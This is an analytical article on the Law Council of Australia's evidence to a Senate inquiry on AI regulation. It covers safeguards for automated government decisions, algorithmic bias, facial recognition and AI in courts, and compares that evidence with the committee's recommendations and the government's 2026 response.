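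Human involvement can also be nominal. In its 2026 submission, the Law Council described a tool that sets funding levels for people seeking aged care. Under the legislation, caseworkers make the decisions, but lawyers in the field reported that caseworkers had little authority to depart from the algorithm's result. A right to human review does little to protect people unless the reviewer has the time and power to disagree.

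Random audits help people who never complain, but they find common faults more reliably than rare ones. An audit of 300 random decisions has a 99.8 per cent chance of including an example of a fault that affects one decision in 50, but only about a 26 per cent chance if the fault affects one in 1,000. The Law Council wanted audits to pay particular attention to groups with little access to lawyers, which in practice means sampling more decisions about those groups.

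Publication would take little effort by comparison, but there is evidence that agencies won't do it reliably unprompted. The Law Council cited an October 2025 review by the privacy and information regulator, which found that 74 per cent of agencies with authority to automate decisions had not disclosed their use of automation in the information they publish under freedom of information law.

Although it opposed a single AI Act, the Law Council wanted a central regulator, mainly to oversee automated decisions. Agencies share the same administrative law duties when making these decisions, whatever their field. The Law Council acknowledged that the regulator would need enough funding to be effective.

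Most of the listed safeguards apply only to powers that parliament gives to officials. Someone refused a loan by a bank's algorithm would gain no right to reasons or human review from these safeguards. Yet the Law Council said that public and private organisations should both be transparent and fair, and it opposed a broad distinction between them.

Terry Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms after Robodebt protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of harm from automation in human services. The Law Council's list is open to some of the same criticism, since notice, reasons and review all help one person at a time. The suitability assessment, audits and regulator are the parts that could stop a bad scheme as a whole.

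The Law Council returned to the subject in January 2025, when the Attorney-General's Department, in *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), was consulting on protections for people affected by government automation. It repeated its 2023 recommendations almost word for word. In its summary of the submission, *Use of Automated Decision-making by Government* (2025), the Law Council called a consistent framework "imperative" and added the example of Horizon, the British Post Office computer system whose faults led to wrongful prosecutions. The contributors changed more than the recommendations did. The Law Council's Administrative Law Committee took part this time, according to the Council's account of the submission. The Law Society of NSW, in *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2025), also drew on its public law and government solicitors' committees.

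### Bias

The Law Council considered algorithmic bias, a systematic error that leads to unfair outcomes, one of AI's most significant risks. It was especially concerned about Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people and people from other cultural and language backgrounds. The Law Council's first example of bias was an Amazon hiring tool that favoured words such as "executed" and "captured", which men used more often in their résumés. Deleting sex or race from the data is not enough to prevent this kind of bias, because a program can still disadvantage women by using details such as word choice as a substitute for sex.

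The second example was the facial recognition error that led to the arrest of Robert Williams, who is African American. The Law Council attributed the error to training data in which white men's faces were overrepresented. One wrong match can't establish that, because showing bias requires comparing error rates across groups. Police also chose to act on the match, so the case raises concerns about human oversight as much as about data.

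The Law Council told the senators that regulation should strive to keep data, processing and results "free from bias". In 2023 it had asked for appropriate risk management, a more realistic standard. It also wanted the government to consult affected groups and, where appropriate, involve them in design.

### Facial recognition and social scoring

The Law Council wanted a law on facial recognition, and a pause on high-risk uses until parliament passed one. Australian police had reportedly used the technology without a suitable legal framework, and sometimes without their organisation's approval. Federal police and three state forces had used a database that the company Clearview AI built from social media. A 2019 bill to authorise face matching by Commonwealth agencies lapsed in 2022 after a parliamentary committee found its safeguards inadequate, but the government's website still offered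 matching services in 2023.

The pause followed a 2021 recommendation by the Human Rights Commission. It is hard to reconcile with the Law Council's general preference for responding to harm after it occurs, but it suits a technology whose mistakes can lead to wrongful detention. Police would lose some legitimate uses in the meantime, and the Law Council did not estimate the size of that loss.

The Law Council objected even more strongly to social scoring, in which an authority uses AI surveillance to rate people's conduct and rewards or penalises them for it. It called this a fundamental violation of the right to privacy and reputation. It accepted credit scores because the Privacy Act limits what goes into them and how lenders use them. That distinction would be harder to apply to the Law Council's example of a car insurer whose program judged a driver by career success, because the score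 has a commercial purpose but relies on information from an unrelated part of the driver's life.

### Privacy and a human rights charter

The Law Council thought European privacy law, as the courts there apply it, protected people better than Australia's. In its 2026 submission, it compared the rules on automated decisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits purely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with some exceptions, and lets people contest a decision and obtain human review. In February 2025 the EU's highest court held that people are also entitled to an explanation they can understand, and that disclosing the algorithm is not enough. Australia has no comparable general right, and the disclosure duty that begins on 10 December 2026 will not create one.

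The Law Council's broader remedy was a federal charter of human rights, which it had recommended since at least 2020. Australia has signed the main human rights treaties, but no federal charter gives effect to them. The Law Council suggested harm minimisation as a stopgap, though this can produce different results from a charter. A regulator concerned only with harm might accept a surveillance system that does a little damage to many people and prevents some crime, whereas under a right to privacy the government would have to justify the intrusion even if the damage was small. A charter would probably protect people less from private companies, since charters such as Victoria's mainly bind public authorities, and the Amazon example would remain a matter for discrimination law.

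The Law Council cited deepfakes in recent elections in Argentina and Slovakia, and supported a law on truth in political advertising, with South Australia's as a possible model. It wanted the law drafted carefully so that it would cover AI, and asked the government to protect freedom of political communication. It also said that a proposed law on online misinformation should balance preventing harm against freedom of expression. A truth-in-advertising law would work better against a local campaign that the authorities can identify than against anonymous or foreign fakes.

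### AI in the courts

When discussing the benefits of machine learning, the Law Council wrongly told the senators that Estonia's justice ministry had in 2022 "implemented a project" to create an AI judge for small claims. The ministry had denied in February 2022, in *Estonia does not develop AI Judge*, that there was any such project or even the ambition for one. It blamed a misleading 2019 article in the magazine Wired. The Law Council relied on a university article published in September 2022, after the denial.

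The ministry was in fact planning to automate a simple procedure for payment orders, and was using machine learning to transcribe hearings and remove names from judgments. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026), the country now has a semi-automated procedure for claims of up to €8,000, in which a computer issues orders using information the parties supply. This can reduce a court's workload, but the computer does not hear both sides and decide who is right.

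The example of an AI judge also conflicted with the Law Council's position. In paragraph 168 of the attached 2023 submission, it opposed AI and automated decisions in courtrooms and the wider justice system, apart from automated transcription. It was worried about systems that use past data to predict future outcomes, because a judge has to consider all the circumstances of the case. An AI judge would be the clearest breach of that principle, yet the Law Council presented one to the senators as an opportunity, with only a general warning about the challenges of AI.

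In paragraph 168, the Law Council said automation was inappropriate for decisions that could significantly affect individual liberties and freedoms. Elsewhere in the same document, it asked only for "some level of human oversight" where automation directly affects rights and freedoms. A decision to detain a migrant could fall under either statement, so it is unclear whether the Law Council would oppose automating it or accept automation with oversight. In 2024 it said some decisions might need to remain with humans, but did not list them. It first wanted the government to disclose which decisions it already automated.

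The Law Council also wanted protection for people who use AI in place of a lawyer. State laws restrict who may give legal advice, but nothing regulated AI tools that produce it for the public. A contract written by such a tool can look sound even if it contains an invented or unsuitable clause. The risk is real, but lawyers also have a commercial interest in limiting these tools, and the Law Council did not weigh the risk against the needs of people who can't afford a lawyer. In *Artificial Intelligence Use in the Federal Court of Australia* (2025), its summary of a submission to that court, it acknowledged benefits and risks of generative AI and supported consistent expectations for its use in litigation.

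## How did the committee's report and the government's response compare with this evidence?

The committee rejected the Law Council's advice against an AI Act but agreed with much of its evidence on automated decisions. The government did not closely follow either the committee or the Law Council. It decided against an AI Act but dropped the mandatory guardrails that the Law Council had thought could work. In April 2026 it was still developing a law on automated decisions by its own agencies.

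### The 13 recommendations

The Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) lists 13 recommendations, several of them on subjects that the Law Council barely touched.

| No. | What the committee recommended | The Law Council's evidence | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A whole-of-economy law on high-risk AI (Option 3) | Preferred existing laws and targeted new ones; later preferred Option 2 | Conflict |
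| 2 | Define high-risk uses by principles, with a non-exhaustive list of examples | Supported this when it responded to the guardrails paper | Agreement |
| 3 | Put general-purpose models on that list | Wanted technology-neutral rules, but later saw merit in AI-specific laws for general-purpose AI | Partial agreement |
| 4 | More support for Australia's own ("sovereign") AI capability | One short section on a responsible AI industry | Little to compare |
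| 5–7 | Treat AI that affects rights at work as high-risk; apply work safety law to AI; consult workers and employers | No section on work, though its first example of bias was a hiring tool | Little to compare |
| 8–10 | Keep consulting creators; make developers disclose and pay for copyright works; consider payment for AI outputs | Asked only for prompt attention to copyright | Same concern, far less detail |
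| 11 | Carry out the Privacy Act review's proposals on automated decisions | Wanted notice, reasons and review | Agreement |
| 12 | Carry out Robodebt recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 | Wanted a legal framework and a central regulator | Agreement |
| 13 | Coordinate the growth of AI infrastructure | Did not answer the environmental term of reference | Nothing to compare |

The committee did not adopt some of the Law Council's firmest requests, which were for parliament to ban uses with unacceptable risks, regulate facial recognition and pass a human rights charter. It noted concerns about social scoring and facial recognition databases but recommended no bans. Its scheme would treat dangerous uses as high-risk, and under the proposed guardrails a company could generally proceed with a high-risk use if it tested, documented and supervised the system.

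### The committee's case for an AI Act

The committee thought the "breadth and scale" of the threats from high-risk AI called for a comprehensive law. It rejected Option 1, which would add the guardrails to existing laws, because it expected siloed and inconsistent rules. It saw merit in Option 2, framework legislation with amendments to existing Acts, but feared that without an economy-wide law some rights would "fall through the cracks" while parliament dealt with other priorities, and that parliament would have to keep updating its reforms across many Acts. The committee added in its chapter on regulation that a single Act would still leave room for targeted changes to other laws, such as workplace safety laws.

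The Law Council warned that an AI Act would soon need revision. The committee's point about updating many Acts answers this warning, at least for duties common to every industry.

The committee handled duplication less well. It conceded that an AI Act could duplicate existing duties and said that the government should minimise this, but did not say how. A company that makes diagnostic software, for example, would want to know whether approval by the medicines regulator would also satisfy the new Act.

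The committee's weakest reason was consistency with other countries. It said the EU, Canada, Britain and the United States, including Colorado, had similar approaches in force or planned. By its own account, Canada's bill was still before parliament, Britain had only announced plans for one, and the main American federal measure was an executive order. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, and President Trump revoked the order that month. The Law Council's doubt that countries would settle on one model now looks well founded.

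The committee also overlooked a good argument against Option 2, which is that it might not reach AI developers, the companies that had most frustrated the senators.

### General-purpose models

The senators asked Google which of 28 named products and services had supplied user data for training its AI. Google replied that it trained its models only on publicly available data. Meta confirmed that it had used public posts on Facebook and Instagram going back to 2007, but did not say whether it had used private messages. After these exchanges, the committee wanted the law to name general-purpose models, including the large language models behind chatbots, as high-risk.

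Naming general-purpose AI models in this way is hard to reconcile with technology neutrality, because a model is a technology and not a use. One person may use a chatbot to write a birthday message while an employer uses the same model to reject job applicants, and the Law Council's principle would regulate those two uses differently. But by October 2024 the Law Council was willing to accept AI-specific laws for general-purpose AI. Naming the models also addresses a problem Peter Leonard raised at the hearing, that developers cannot foresee every use, because their duties would begin before anyone chose a use.

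The committee's stated reasons were less convincing. Several of them, such as market power and evasive answers, are complaints about Amazon, Google and Meta, and have little to do with how dangerous a model is. The committee also argued that any firm with the resources to build such a model could afford to comply. This is true of those three companies, but the recommendation has no size threshold, so it could also apply to a university that releases a small language model. The Law Council had opposed rules that single out large providers, but rules that treat all providers alike can burden small ones.

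### Where the committee cited the Law Council

The committee cites the Law Council in nine paragraphs of the chapter on regulation. Most of these citations support descriptions of risks, such as the danger of convincing fakes, or of overseas policy, such as the British and American approaches. Only one concerns what Australia should do, and it supports Recommendation 2.

The committee did not mention anywhere in the chapter that the Law Council opposed an AI Act. It cited the broadcaster SBS, the Financial Services Council, the Governance Institute of Australia, the industry group DIGI and the Human Rights Commissioner, Lorraine Finlay, for the view that Australia should rely on existing laws where it can. It then wrote that such arguments came "particularly from the big tech companies developing general purpose AI models". Of the five, only DIGI, whose members include Google and Meta, represents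 such companies. Readers would have found it harder to attribute the argument to commercial interest if they had known that the national body of the legal profession agreed with it.

The Law Council of Australia set out its preferred approach to AI in five points on one page of its submission. The committee quoted two of them in its chapter on automated decisions, the calls for "comprehensive regulatory reform" of automated decision-making and for a "bespoke approach" suited to Australia. It left out the point directly above them, which opposed an AI Act. It also presented the "bespoke approach" as advice on automated decisions, although the Law Council was writing about AI regulation in general.

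In its conclusions, the committee named the Law Council as a supporter only of Recommendation 2, and there it was referring to the Law Council's submission to the industry department, not its evidence to the inquiry. The Law Society of New South Wales had suggested the same combination of principles and examples in its letter of 27 September 2024 to the Law Council. It thought principles would keep the law flexible, while examples would make it clearer to developers and deployers what the law covered. It cited the guidance for Australia's critical infrastructure law as a precedent.

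The two Coalition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, objected that a list would be redundant if the principles were robust enough. But a company deciding whether to pay for testing does not know how a regulator would apply the principles, and a list of examples would help it.

### Agreement and influence on automated decisions

The committee used the Law Council's evidence more fully in its chapter on automated decisions, which cites the Law Council in thirteen paragraphs. According to the footnotes, five of these draw on Leonard's evidence at the hearing. The citations cover the Law Council's main themes, including explanations that people can understand, random audits, and decisions that only humans should make.

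It is much harder to show that the Law Council changed the outcome, because in recommendations 11 and 12 the committee called on the government to carry out proposals that predate the inquiry. The Privacy Act review reported in February 2023 and the Robodebt royal commission in July. By the end of that year, the government had agreed to the relevant privacy proposals and accepted both Robodebt recommendations.

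Other witnesses made the same requests. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS) wanted people to receive reasons for a decision, an understandable explanation of any AI involved and a fair chance to challenge the decision. The committee cited ACOSS, not the Law Council, when it connected a new oversight body with the Robodebt commission.

The Law Council's influence is clearest in the committee's wording. The Law Council had asked for a "meaningful and intelligible explanation" of AI systems, and the committee concluded that meaningful transparency requires "intelligible explanations" covering much the same details. The committee also reused the phrase "comprehensive regulatory reform", attributing it to "inquiry participants". The Law Council probably helped the committee explain its position, but the committee would probably have made both recommendations anyway.

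Recommendation 12 is firmer than its source because it calls for the government to implement the two Robodebt reforms, not just consider them. Recommendation 11 would fill a gap in the Law Council's list of safeguards by including Proposal 19.3 of the Privacy Act review, a right to request meaningful information about substantially automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The right would extend beyond government decisions because the Privacy Act also covers many private organisations.

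The committee did not take up the Law Council's more detailed proposals. The Law Council wanted a comprehensive audit of the Commonwealth's use of automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department told the senators that it had not done one, but the committee did not recommend it. The committee also acknowledged that the law was unclear about which decisions agencies should not automate, but made no specific proposal to clarify it.

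### The other senators and the interim report

McGrath and Reynolds came closer than the majority to the Law Council's position on an AI Act. They did not necessarily oppose such an Act but thought parliament should use it only as a last resort, to fill gaps that amending existing laws could not close. They too relied on business and governance groups and did not mention the Law Council. Their main concern was productivity, whereas the Law Council's was that a single Act would date quickly and overlap with other laws. They reserved their position on automated decisions until the Attorney-General's Department had finished consulting.

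The Greens and Senator Pocock added their own recommendations. In its response to the inquiry, the Australian Government (2026) dealt with one of the Greens' recommendations under automated decision-making and three of Pocock's under AI safety and elections.

The committee's interim report of October 2024 dealt with elections. The Law Council had asked for a law on truth in political advertising and a duty to disclose AI-generated content. The committee was more cautious and called for voluntary codes before the next federal election, covering watermarking and credentials that record where content came from. It also asked the government to review stronger measures, including mandatory codes and a ban on political deepfakes during election periods.

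McGrath and Reynolds objected to labels because a broad definition of AI covers predictive text and routine image adjustments, so cautious campaigners would label everything and voters would learn nothing from the label. This objection applies equally to the Law Council's disclosure duty, but Parliament could meet most of it by limiting the duty to realistic depictions of things that never happened.

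In 2024 the government introduced a bill to ban misleading electoral communications and require a statement on digitally modified material. By 2026 it was waiting for a parliamentary inquiry into the 2025 election before considering further changes to electoral law. A government taskforce had found that AI did not interfere with the running of that election.

### The end of the mandatory guardrails

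The government announced its general policy in a National AI Plan on 2 December 2025, four months before it responded to the committee's report. *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, by Burrett, Gordon and McQuillen (2025) of the law firm MinterEllison, told clients that there would be no standalone AI Act and that the government would consider where existing laws needed strengthening, with a focus on high-risk AI. *Australia's AI Plan*, by the law firm Mallesons, described a "light touch" approach that relied on existing laws instead of mandatory guardrails.

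By dropping the guardrails, the government rejected all three options in its 2024 paper, including the Law Council's preferred option and the committee's.

The government's formal response, dated March 2026, reached the House of Representatives on 1 April, sixteen months after the final report. The government grouped the recommendations by theme instead of accepting or rejecting each one. It placed Recommendations 1 to 3 under AI safety and regulation, where it said that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. It did not mention an AI Act, the guardrails or a definition of high-risk AI, which implies that it had rejected all three recommendations.

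The main new institution is an AI Safety Institute, funded with $29.8 million over four years. It will test frontier models (the most capable AI systems) and help ministers and regulators keep the law up to date, but it will not be a regulator. Its advisory role resembles that of the taskforce the Law Council proposed, though the taskforce would have concentrated on law reform and much of the institute's work is technical. The government did not say that developers would have to cooperate with the institute or fix the problems it finds.

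Some of the government's other measures fit the Law Council's method well. In August 2024 parliament clarified an existing law in technology-neutral terms, amending the Criminal Code so that offences of sharing sexual material without consent expressly cover images made or altered with AI "or other technologies". On labelling, however, the Law Council had wanted a binding duty, and the government instead published a guide for businesses in December 2025.

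On copyright, the government ruled out a text and data mining exception, which would have let developers train AI on protected works without permission. It was still considering licensing and a cheaper way to bring small claims, but did not commit to the disclosure of training material that the committee called for in Recommendation 9.

Babak Abedin of Macquarie University called the Plan "an important and overdue step" in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* (2025). Digital Rights Watch's *Media Release* (2025) welcomed more power for regulators and the continued ambition for privacy reform, but said these were aspirations, not commitments. The group, which had appeared at the same hearing as the Law Council, wanted separate AI legislation and accused the government of not wanting to regulate big technology companies' systems before they harm people. The Law Council does not appear to have published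 a reaction.

There is also little reason to credit the Law Council with the government's decision against an AI Act. Business groups and the Coalition senators had also favoured existing laws, and the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had recommended against AI rules stricter than those overseas. The government did not mention the Law Council in its response, and it adopted only the first half of the Law Council's position, which was to use existing laws first and write binding new ones where those fell short.

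### Automated decisions after the report

The government's response on automated decisions was more favourable to the Law Council, but it consisted mostly of promises. The Attorney-General's Department was developing a consistent legislative framework for government services, with safeguards and transparency requirements. The framework would be technology-neutral, so it would cover simple calculations like Robodebt's as well as AI. The government gave no date for a bill. It repeated that it had accepted Recommendation 17.2 but did not describe any body to monitor automated decisions, so it did not answer the Law Council's request for a central regulator.

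The government appears to have retreated on the right to request information. It agreed to Proposal 19.3 in September 2023, but in 2026 it said only that it was "considering" the proposal as part of its work on government services. If it confines the right to those services, people will have no such right against banks, insurers or employers.

One new duty starts on 10 December 2026. Under amendments that parliament passed in 2024, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies which kinds of decisions affecting people's rights or interests they substantially automate, and which kinds of personal information they use in doing so. The privacy regulator has been preparing guidance on the duty, and LSJ, the New South Wales law society's journal, reported that two of the society's committees contributed to the Law Council's submission on it in June 2026.

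The duty requires much less than the Law Council wanted, which was notice and reasons for each decision. Had it applied to Robodebt, a person who received a debt notice could have learned from the agency's privacy policy that it used income data to raise debts automatically. But the policy would not have had to explain that the agency averaged the data, which was the unlawful step.
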